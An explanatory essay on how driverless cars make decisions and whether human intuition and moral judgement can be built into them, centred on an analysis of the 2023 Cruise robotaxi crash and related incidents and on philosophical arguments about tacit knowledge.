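# Human Intuition and Moral Judgement in Driverless Cars Facing Unfamiliar Situations

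## How a driverless car decides, and what counts as an unfamiliar situation

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes, with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers and regulators call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, lists the system's tasks as steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn, and does not include choosing the destination. A driverless car that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and now leads the industry, had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no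 AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

Over that sort of distance, a car will meet situations nobody planned for. Human drivers meet them too, and mostly cope by intuition, which means quickly recognising what a situation is and what it calls for, without reasoning step by step. After a robotaxi in San Francisco moved off with a pedestrian underneath it in October 2023, people began to ask publicly whether anyone can build that ability into a car, along with the moral judgement that often goes with it. The answer depends on how the car makes decisions.

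### From sensors to steering

A robotaxi driving down a two-way city street has an ordinary decision to make. Ahead of it, a cyclist is approaching a delivery van that blocks the lane, and a car is coming the other way. The robotaxi can pass the cyclist now or hang back.

A driverless car bases its decisions on data from its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three kinds its cars carry. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the shape of things in three dimensions. Cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works even in heavy rain, fog or dust. The car also stores a detailed map, so its computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

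The software merges all this into a scene model, a running estimate of what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. For the street with the van, the scene model might include a stationary van 40 metres ahead, a cyclist 25 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h, and an oncoming car moving at 40 km/h. Any mistake made here carries over into later stages. If the software has labelled the cyclist as a post, the later stages will not predict that the cyclist will swing out around the van.

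The system then predicts where each road user in the scene model could be over the next few seconds, usually by assigning probabilities to several possible futures. For example, it might assign a high probability to a cyclist pulling out to the left and a lower one to her stopping behind a van.

The planner then chooses the robotaxi's own path and speed. One common way to do this is to generate many candidate paths and score each with a cost function, a formula that adds up everything undesirable about a path, so that the lowest score wins. A toy version, with invented numbers, would be

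cost = 1,000 × (probability of a collision) + 1 × (seconds lost).

Suppose that passing the cyclist now carries a collision probability of 0.01 and loses no time, for a cost of 10. Hanging back carries a probability of 0.0001 and loses six seconds, for a cost of 6.1, so the car hangs back. If the collision weight were 500 instead of 1,000, the costs would be 5 and 6.05, and the car would pull out. Real planners have many more terms, but the example shows that the choice of weight is an ethical judgement. An engineer makes that judgement months before the manoeuvre by setting the weight, or a training process determines it by fitting the weight to recorded driving.

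The controls turn the chosen path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats many times a second. AI Engineer (2025) summarised a conference talk that uses the same division, in which perception covers the current state of the world, prediction covers its future states, and planning covers turns, acceleration and steering.

### One network in place of the stages

Early systems used separate software for each small job. Waymo had one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green, and the company now says that such a collection becomes impossible to maintain at scale. A neural network can take over any of these jobs, or several at once. Its builders train it on recorded examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are close to the right ones. A network that predicts traffic is trained on recordings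 of how traffic moved, and one that plans the car's driving can be trained on recordings of what drivers did.

Taken to its extreme, this approach produces a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, which engineers call an end-to-end design. Unless its builders add them, such a network has no list of objects that a person can inspect and no written weight for the cyclist. It learns any trade-off between safety and delay from the examples and stores it somewhere among millions or billions of numbers.

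Axios names the carmaker Tesla and the self-driving developers Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems. Tesla used to write its driving code by hand, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the company as saying it stopped because "codifying human values was really difficult."

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which two networks process sensor data in parallel. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties. The slower one is a vision-language model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini so that it can draw on general knowledge of the world. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive past, but the language model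 can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Both networks feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The full-size models are too big to run on a vehicle, so Waymo uses them to train smaller models that can.

A separate layer of software then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It can do this because the networks output readable information, such as objects and road layout, alongside their internal codes. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates.

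It is hard to judge how much weight to give that, because neither the interview nor Waymo's post on its ten lessons includes test results for the comparison. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would reward its head start. The contrast with Tesla is smaller than the argument suggests. Understanding AI notes that Waymo's researchers have published a model of their own, EMMA, that goes straight from camera data to planned paths. Learned networks do most of the driving in both companies' cars, but Waymo has added a place outside the network where someone can write down a limit.

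Engineers could add human judgement to a car with separate stages by writing a rule or a weight into a specific line of code, but in an end-to-end car they would have to do so mainly through the training examples.

### Inside the design domain, outside the training data

A network that learns from examples is dependable only to the extent that those examples match what it meets on the road. Its training distribution is the range of situations in its data and how often each occurs. Suppose tests on recordings held back from training show that a system makes a serious error in one scene out of 10,000. That rate is a fair forecast for driving in which scenes come up in the same proportions as in the recordings. But if one kind of scene makes up only one in ten million of the recorded scenes, the system could fail at it every time and the measured error rate would rise by only a thousandth of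 its value.

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, situation is one that differs so much from the training data that the system's past performance is no guide to what it will do. Every new camera image differs at least slightly from the training images, and there is no agreed threshold for how much difference makes a situation unfamiliar.

People often confuse meeting a situation unlike the training data with leaving the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to drive. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company deploying driverless cars to state this domain in its application and certify that it designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company can meet most of that requirement using a map, a clock and a weather report. Nobody can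 certify the same for the training distribution, because no instrument directly measures how much a scene differs from the training data, although programs called novelty monitors try to estimate it.

"Edge case" is looser than either term. Engineers use it for a rare situation that strains the system, but how often a fleet meets such a situation depends on how much it drives. Waymo's fleet covers millions of miles a week, so it meets a once-in-a-million-miles event several times a week. An edge case can also become familiar while remaining rare. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator that can generate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, events that its cars could almost never record in any quantity. With enough simulated encounters, elephants enter the training distribution, at least to the extent that simulated elephants behave like real ones. The company concedes that it is impossible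 to find every edge case on the road, and a simulator helps mainly with those that people or models generate.

An everyday scene can fall within the design domain but have little like it in the training data. For example, a police officer might stand in a junction after a minor collision and wave traffic through a red light on a dry weekday afternoon. The company has mapped the street, and its cars have driven it thousands of times. The scene meets every condition of the design domain. The objects are also familiar, and a scene model could label each of them correctly: a pedestrian, a traffic light and some stationary cars.

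The red light and the officer are hard to interpret together. In nearly all recorded driving, a red light means stop and a person standing in the road is a reason to wait. If the officer is waving the car through, the wave overrides both, since traffic law generally puts an officer's directions above the signal. But the wave may be for the cross traffic or the car behind. A planner that has learned the usual pattern will hold the car at the line and the queue behind it will grow, even though each of its components is working as intended. It is worse for the car to act on a wave meant for someone else, because it then drives through a red light into moving traffic.

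Waymo gives hand signals at a collision as an example of situations "far outside its standard training data", and says that its vision-language model helps by supplying hints about what the gestures mean. The hints go to faster networks because, Waymo says, the language model is too slow for real-time control and its spatial understanding is too poor for driving. The example may understate the difficulty of unfamiliar situations, because a company has already started to prepare for any situation it can name, and the ones nobody has anticipated are harder.

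When a driverless car can no longer drive normally, it performs a fallback, which aims to reach a minimal risk condition. California's rules define this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car advice or answers while the car keeps control of its own movement. The rules treat steering or braking from afar as a different job, done by a remote driver.

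The risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a car that loses key sensors when it hits a deer, and stops in a live traffic lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Under the industry's standard definition, that stop can count as a minimal risk condition, even though the same car would have reached the shoulder if its system had been working. Drafters of United Nations rules on automated driving seem to be moving to a more modest term. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems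 is not yet in force. A notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July gives member countries six months to object.

### What the word "judgement" covers

When people say that a car lacks judgement, they may mean any of three abilities. Suppose a driver on a wet evening passes a parked car with its door open and what looks like a coat lying beside it. The first ability is recognition, which is mostly intuitive, and she uses it when she realises that the coat is a person. The second is moral judgement in the narrow sense, deciding what one ought to do in view of the people affected and the reasons that apply. She considers the person who may be hurt, the traffic close behind her and the passenger who will miss a train, and concludes that she ought to stop. The third is acting on that conclusion, in this case by braking, which people regularly fail to do even when they have decided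 that they ought to stop.

In a driverless car, the scene model and prediction handle recognition, with help from a language model if there is one. The burning vehicle and the police officer are mostly recognition problems, and better recognition might solve them without anyone settling an ethical question. Weighing happens in the cost function, or in whatever a network has learned in its place, and it is debatable whether that weighing is the car's own or left over from its makers. The car has no separate step of being moved to act, because the lowest-cost path goes straight to the brakes, whereas a reluctant human driver could fail to act on a judgement. This may mean that a car doesn't need motivation, or that nothing is at stake for the car and so it never judges at all, however well it drives.

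There are five main views on encoding human judgement, and they differ over which of these abilities a machine needs. Some philosophers and engineers hold that judgement in new situations cannot be programmed. Others think that engineers can write moral judgement down as rules and numerical penalties. A third group expects cars to learn it from people, most recently through vision-language-action models, which are networks that take in camera images, can reason in words and output driving actions. A fourth view is that a car can do without such judgement as long as it detects unfamiliar situations and stops safely. The fifth is that a remote human should supply the judgement.

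## The argument that a human driver would have stopped to check

One lesson people have drawn from the October 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco is that a human driver would have stopped to look. Cruise, which ran the robotaxi and was mostly owned by General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's Public Utilities Commission after blacking out parts of the engineering report. Koopman then combined the two reports' timelines into one.

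### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman on the far side of the junction stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

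| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The software detects the woman and correctly labels her a pedestrian | slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
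| −2.0 | The software loses its steady track of her | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
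| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane. Its software predicted that she would be clear in time, and she was, though Koopman thinks that speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk may have broken California traffic law. Then, 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan became consistent with a collision between them. The planner compared each path with the robotaxi's own and found no conflict, but it did not compare the two with each other. The robotaxi therefore kept driving, although it had the data to predict the collision beside it.

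Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided any contact with her if the software had sent a brake command no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. The software sent the command about half a second after that point.

A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows human drivers 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt from that speed. Someone who started reacting the moment the Nissan hit her would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop and had only 2.9. Exponent also suggests that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but this seems inconsistent with its own stopping calculation, which would have left the software more than two seconds to spare. Still, the comparison gives human drivers no clear advantage in avoiding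 the first impact, and the argument about stopping to check concerns what the robotaxi did 1.83 seconds after that impact.

### Why the robotaxi moved off again

After any impact, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit and on which side, graded the collision by how likely it was to have injured someone, and chose a response based on that grade. The car made an emergency stop and stayed there after collisions graded as more serious, but after some of the less serious ones it pulled over into the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

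The software worked out where an impact had happened from the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar could pick up only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact, and commanded the robotaxi to pull over.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which satisfied the requirement for a place to stop, but the stored map mislabelled the edge of the lane and the software rejected the spot. With a correct map, the robotaxi would presumably have stayed where it was despite misreading the collision as a side impact. Exponent names that misreading as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

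The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the robotaxi's final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already moving. The dragging ended because the woman's body resisted the car's motion, making one wheel turn out of step with the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the vehicle. Without that fault, according to Koopman, the robotaxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

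### The argument in steps

In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, points out that a driver who hits someone may be unable to see the person afterwards but knows that they "have not just disappeared". He says this sense of object persistence would lead people to stop and check whether the person needs medical attention. He adds that people in a totally new situation use judgement rather than simply repeating what they did in the most similar situation they remember.

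The argument's other source is Exponent, which is less expected because it was working for Cruise and most of its comparisons with human drivers favour the robotaxi. But on the car's second movement, Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have realised that the car had hit something, and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation."

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

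1. A driver who has just hit someone knows that the person is still there, even when the person is out of sight.
2. A driver who knows this stops and checks before moving again.
3. Nobody needs to have prepared the driver for that particular collision, because a general understanding of people and objects is enough.
4. A driverless car has no such understanding. In a situation that its rules and training did not cover, it either applies a response meant for some other situation or halts.
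5. Situations of that kind never run out.

So a driverless car will eventually drive on where a human driver would have stopped to check, no matter how well its makers prepare it.

Exponent's concession supports only the first two steps of the argument, and only for a driver who is paying attention. Brown supplies the remaining steps. Exponent cites no source for the concession, although it cites published research for its estimates of reaction times. The claim is still very plausible, and a company's own consultants had no motive to invent it.

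The first step holds up well, but the difference between the human driver and the machine is smaller than it seems. Exponent's attentive driver knows only that there has been "an impact of some sort", and the robotaxi's software had also detected an impact. It had even classified what it hit as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, because Cruise had programmed it to do so by default for anything that was not a vehicle or another large object. But the software did not keep track of that person. A second and a half after the wheel ran over her, its scene model no longer included an injured woman who had to be somewhere close by.

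### Whether people do stop

The same crash provides a counterexample to the second step, because the Nissan's human driver hit the woman, braked to a halt and then fled. San Francisco police found that driver most at fault and cited violations including section 20001(a) of the California Vehicle Code, which requires a driver in a crash that injures someone to stop at the scene. The duty goes beyond stopping, and AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Project Synopsis* (2025) defines a hit-and-run as leaving without helping the injured, exchanging insurance details or calling for help.

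Many human drivers flee after a crash. According to AAA (2026), the American motoring association, a driver fled in 15% of all the crashes that US police recorded in 2023, the highest share in any recent year. Its research arm, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, puts the total at more than 900,000 crashes, with over 240,000 injuries and 2,872 deaths. The share is higher for pedestrian deaths. *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that hit-and-run drivers struck 24% of the pedestrians who died in US traffic crashes in 2024. In California, the share was lower among fatal crashes. AAA Mountain West Group's *Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes Reach Record High, AAA Foundation Study Finds* (2026) reports that 10.5% of the state's 28,489 fatal crashes between 2017 and 2023 were hit-and-runs.

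Most of the crashes that drivers fled cannot have hurt anyone, since there were roughly 240,000 injuries across 900,000 crashes, so the 15% is not the chance that a driver abandons an injured person. The figure for pedestrian deaths is closer to the San Francisco case, and it means that about three in four of those victims were not struck by a hit-and-run driver. None of these statistics records whether a driver who stayed looked under the car before moving it. The second step is a claim about what "a human" would do after hitting someone. It is probably true of most drivers, but many act differently.

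Kasha and Tefft report in *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* that police eventually caught slightly less than half of the drivers who left fatal crashes. Of those caught, two in five had no valid licence and more than half were driving a vehicle they didn't own. Some drivers may not have noticed that they had hit someone, but an unlicensed driver in someone else's car has an obvious reason to avoid the police, and can only act on that reason after understanding what has happened. Such a driver recognises the situation, and perhaps also judges that they should stop, but leaves anyway. The robotaxi had no such reason to leave. It moved because it failed to recognise the situation, and would have stayed still if its scene model had put the woman in the right place.

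A driverless car doesn't fear consequences, but the people at the company that runs it still can. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted the city's emergency dispatchers, though the remote staff had seen and heard the collision. A bystander made the emergency call. In the following days Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before its robotaxi hit the woman, and did not point out the dragging when it briefed state and federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, along with bad internet connections that spoiled some showings of the full video. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. Software can perform a driver's legal duty to stop, but the rest of the duty depends on people at the company.

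Defenders of the argument can reply that it compares the car with a careful driver, not an average one. Exponent's driver is "alert and attentive", and the law holds everyone to the duty to stop, including the many who break it. That seems a fair standard for a machine, provided it is applied consistently. Koopman complains that Exponent changed its standard. Its report treats the robotaxi as a highly skilled machine when explaining why it accelerated towards the woman, as an inexperienced one when explaining why it missed the coming collision, and then considers what a reasonable human could have managed when judging the late braking. Critics of driverless cars can make the same mistake in reverse if they compare a machine's worst recorded failure with a careful person's ordinary conduct.

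### Which part of judgement failed

The car dragged the woman because its software had the wrong information about where she was. The record doesn't support describing this as a moral failure in which clearing the lane took priority over her safety. Cruise's engineers had already ranked collisions by likely injury and decided that a car should stay put after the serious ones, so the car's rules already put a struck person ahead of traffic.

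Better values would not have helped on 2 October, because the car never weighed the risk of injuring someone underneath it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 points for injuring someone and one point for every second of blocked traffic. If the scene model gives a one-in-ten chance that somebody is under the car, moving has an expected penalty of 100 points and waiting a minute for help has a penalty of 60, so the car waits. If the scene model contains nobody under the car, the expected penalty for moving is zero, so the car moves. Raising the injury penalty to a million points would make no difference, because it would still be multiplied by zero.

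The same is true of the seconds before the crash. A driver who saw a pedestrian stranded in the next lane with a car heading towards her might well have slowed down by intuition, but not everyone would have had that intuition in time. Exponent says that some reasonable drivers would have noticed the Nissan's impact and responded, while others would have missed it because of glare, the pillar beside the windscreen or because they weren't expecting it.

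The perception error doesn't fully excuse the designers. People mostly stop to check because they don't know what is under the car. Checking is useful when the driver may have misread the scene, and it requires only enough doubt to make moving seem reckless. Cruise's software went from a full stop to pulling away in a twentieth of a second, based on one estimate of where the impact had been. Its designers had decided in advance that, after certain collisions with a presumed person, clearing the lane mattered more than checking. Koopman suspects that they were influenced by criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic, and he calls moving off unaided after such a collision a poor approach to safety. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) says that waiting for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to move would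 have avoided the dragging entirely.

People made a moral judgement in advance about how much certainty a car needs before it moves near someone it may have hurt. They probably had a simple side impact in mind, but the robotaxi applied that judgement when a woman was lying under the chassis.

### What the recall changed

Cruise stopped its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and a week later filed a recall, which NHTSA numbered 23E-086. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of its driving software. According to the report, the software could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the robotaxi still on 2 October.

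That took a month. The missing reflex turned out to be something that engineers could write down once they knew it was missing.

Cruise also estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

The recall did not address the earlier part of the crash. It describes no change to how the car predicts collisions between other road users or to its acceleration towards someone in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road, not only how they behaved after hitting one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the case on 14 January 2025, on the grounds that the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had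 gone out of business. The updated software had run in Cruise's supervised test fleet, but no version of it was still on public roads by then. The claim that the update would have kept the car stationary after the collision therefore rests on Cruise's own analysis.

### The next case

Before the crash, hardly anyone would have listed it among the situations a driverless car should be prepared for. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The argument that a human would have stopped to check is strongest in unforeseen situations like this. A company's ability to repair known faults doesn't answer it, because the argument is about faults nobody has found yet. It is fair to judge the argument by what happened next, and two later cases are relevant.

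On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stationary, empty robotaxi owned by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but stopped again, according to Carrier Management (2025). It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to Zoox's software, which could lose track of a person lying at certain spots next to a car that was stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second. The car could then set off as if nobody were there.

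Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, a safeguard that seems to address the failure in the Cruise crash. But the company relied on it at higher speeds, and the car in the scooter accident was standing still. Zoox fixed the problem within two weeks by updating the software in 270 vehicles to track nearby people better and prevent the car from moving when someone is close. Cruise's recall had been public for 18 months by then, yet the closely related failure at Zoox came to light only after another accident.

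In the other case, late on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car was waiting for passengers on 16th Street in San Francisco when Kit Kat, a well-known shop cat, walked underneath it. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes security footage in which a woman, Meg Brigman, crouches in front of the car and tries to coax him out. When she moved back, the car pulled away and a rear wheel hit him. He died soon afterwards. Waymo had first said that the cat "darted" under the car as it was leaving, but Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site that also obtained the footage, reported that he was underneath for about 25 seconds. Waymo confirmed to the Times that its cars have no sensors on the underside. It said the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path.

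Brigman believes that a human driver would have stopped and asked her whether everything was all right. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in new vehicle technology, told the Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how a passer-by will move, but that this one probably could not tell that a person crouching and peering under it might signal a problem. People make that inference all the time, he said. The evidence about the cat was in the woman's behaviour, so a clear path was the wrong thing for the car to wait for. Cruise's remedy would not have helped, because it dealt with what a car does after a collision and there had not been one yet.

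The cat's death is weaker evidence about human drivers than about the car. Nobody can know what a taxi driver would have done that evening, and a driver looking at a phone might not have noticed the cat or the woman. Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local (2025) that human drivers hit and kill pets "all the time". But she argued that a person would at least have been able to see the cat go under the car, understand that it was still there and check. She connected the case to the Cruise crash, and said that robotaxis lack object permanence because they "don't have a memory".

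Taken literally, that goes too far. The Cruise robotaxi's software had followed the same woman for more than half a minute under a single tracking number, which is a kind of memory. It lacked a rule for what to conclude when a track ended right next to the car. An engineer could write one. Koopman's version is that before the car moves, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. If the software had applied that rule reliably, the Cruise and Zoox cars would both have stayed still. A version of the rule that included animals might also have saved the cat.

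Brown is very likely right that never-before-seen situations will keep coming, but the best reply to the argument's last step is that it doesn't follow that a finite set of rules must fail to cover them. "Do not move until you have accounted for everyone who was near the car" applies to an unlimited number of situations that nobody has described. This rule would make the car wait more, because people disappear behind parked vans and into doorways all day, and the software would have to tell those disappearances from the dangerous kind. The rule also wouldn't help when a stranger crouches and points at something the car has never detected. A rule for that would have to specify which human gestures mean that something is wrong, and people can convey that in more ways than anyone has thought to write down.

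## The view that judgement in new situations cannot be programmed

Some philosophers and engineers extend the point about gestures to good driving in general. They think people cope with new situations through a kind of judgement that nobody can spell out beforehand, so a car that depends on what its makers spelled out beforehand will always lack it. Their case draws partly on video studies of traffic and partly on moral philosophy, and the two support slightly different conclusions.

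### Whether unusual situations ever run out

Brown thinks the whole self-driving project rests on the assumption that the number of unusual situations is finite. If it were, a company could work through them one recall at a time and eventually finish. He thinks there is no such limit, and that people, unlike cars, don't need a close precedent to handle a new situation.

Suppose a piano breaks loose from a removal van and rolls downhill towards a junction. The nearest match in a driver's memory may be a slow vehicle, but anyone who knows what a piano is knows that it can't brake and that the removal crew will probably come running after it. Little of that knowledge comes from driving. A system that could only match the scene against stored traffic scenes could do no better than treat the piano as a slow vehicle, and would expect it to brake.

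Even if the list of unusual situations never ends, the rate of failure can be very low. In an invented example, there are infinitely many kinds of unusual situation, and the k-th most common kind makes up 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total. The three most common kinds therefore account for a half, a sixth and a twelfth of all unusual situations. Once engineers have dealt with the n most common kinds, 1/(n + 1) of unusual situations remain unsolved. After 999 kinds, that share is one in a thousand, although infinitely many kinds remain. If a car meets something unusual every 10,000 miles, it now meets something unsolved every 10 million miles, and a fleet that drives two million miles a week does so every five weeks.

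So the failures become rare but never stop. Nobody seems to know how quickly the real list thins out. If it thins slowly, or if the rarest situations are also the deadliest, Brown's worry is serious.

### Cars that halt

In computer science, the halting problem is the question of whether a program will ever finish running. *The Halting problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) uses the name more literally, for cars that stop in the road. Companies rarely let outsiders see how their cars perform, so the researchers used videos that enthusiasts had posted on YouTube of their rides. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) reports that the team analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, working closely through each sequence rather than conducting a broad survey. The cars were Waymos and Teslas, according to Choi's *Self-driving vehicles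 fall short on understanding social interactions*, and the team concentrated on how road users yield to one another.

When something unusual happened, the cars' most common response was to halt. In one video, a family of four is waiting at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows down and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family steps out, the car starts moving and they jump back, while the passenger calls an apology through the window. Choi also describes a car that had the right of way at a junction but let five others go first.

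In the talk abstract *The halting problem*, Brown (2021) explains why a driverless car's pauses matter even though stopping breaks no traffic rule and is often safe. Drivers use pauses much as speakers do, and a pause can mean "after you". A car that pauses for another reason seems to be giving way. The other driver may go just as the car sets off, or wait for it to move, and sometimes neither can proceed.

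The study is weak evidence about today's cars. Brown's project was already collecting videos of Waymo's taxis and a test version of Tesla's software in 2021, so some of the footage may be five years old. The Teslas also had human drivers supervising them. People choose which rides to film and post, and leave out an unknown number of uneventful ones, so the videos can't show how often cars halt. They also can't show why. The car that stopped for the family may not have recognised the wave, or its software may have recognised it but heavily penalised driving past people at the kerb. Brown could not inspect the software, so his explanation that the cars don't understand social interaction is a reasonable guess.

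More recent reports suggest that part of the problem remains. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, updated in March 2026, Brown describes cars that take a very long time to decide at four-way junctions, then set off at the same moment as someone else and stop again. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a video, posted in December 2025, of three Waymo cars stuck on a street after two of them had touched. InsideEVs, which seems to be covering the same incident, reports that an apparent technician got into one of the cars and moved it. But that standoff involved no human driver for the cars to misread, and all three cars belonged to one company, which could presumably write a procedure for backing up.

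Some cars have also had the opposite fault of not stopping when they should. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes a test in which the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him at a marked crosswalk within a week. Making the cars bolder would fix the halting but make them fail to yield more often.

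Most of these situations are ordinary. Brown mentions cars halting because another driver was slow to enter a junction or because a traffic cone was slightly out of place. A fleet meets such situations every day and can record thousands of examples, so the halting study does little to support his claim about situations that nobody has ever seen. It is better evidence that the cars lacked a skill that is common among people, even if nobody can describe it.

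### Knowledge that its owner cannot state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, most people can pick a face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Hubert Dreyfus used this sort of observation to argue against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when researchers were mostly trying to express intelligence as formal rules. He and his brother Stuart later described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice she also goes by the sound of the engine, and eventually she changes gear without consulting any rule. If the brothers were right, an engineer who asks an expert driver for her rules will get the ones she used as a beginner, and a car programmed with them will drive like a beginner.

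Polanyi and Dreyfus wrote about skill, and McDowell (1979) made a related argument about moral judgement in *Virtue and Reason*. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". It can't work alone, because a kind person also needs a sense of fairness to notice when one person's right to something matters more than the fact that another will be upset. McDowell concludes that the seemingly separate virtues are one complex sensitivity to what situations require.

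McDowell then asks whether anyone could write down what such a person knows, so that each decision would follow by deduction from a general principle and the facts of the case. He finds this quite implausible for any reasonably adult moral outlook. However carefully someone drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong to her. This could happen without her changing her mind, because the rules never fully captured what she thought.

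McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a principle that someone could state. He replies with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and sees nothing wrong. The pupil's earlier answers fitted both the teacher's rule and whatever he was actually doing. If a finite run of correct answers can't prove that someone is following a formula even in arithmetic, consistent moral behaviour can't prove it either. The same reasoning should worry anyone who tests driverless cars, since a car can pass every test so far and still go wrong in a new situation.

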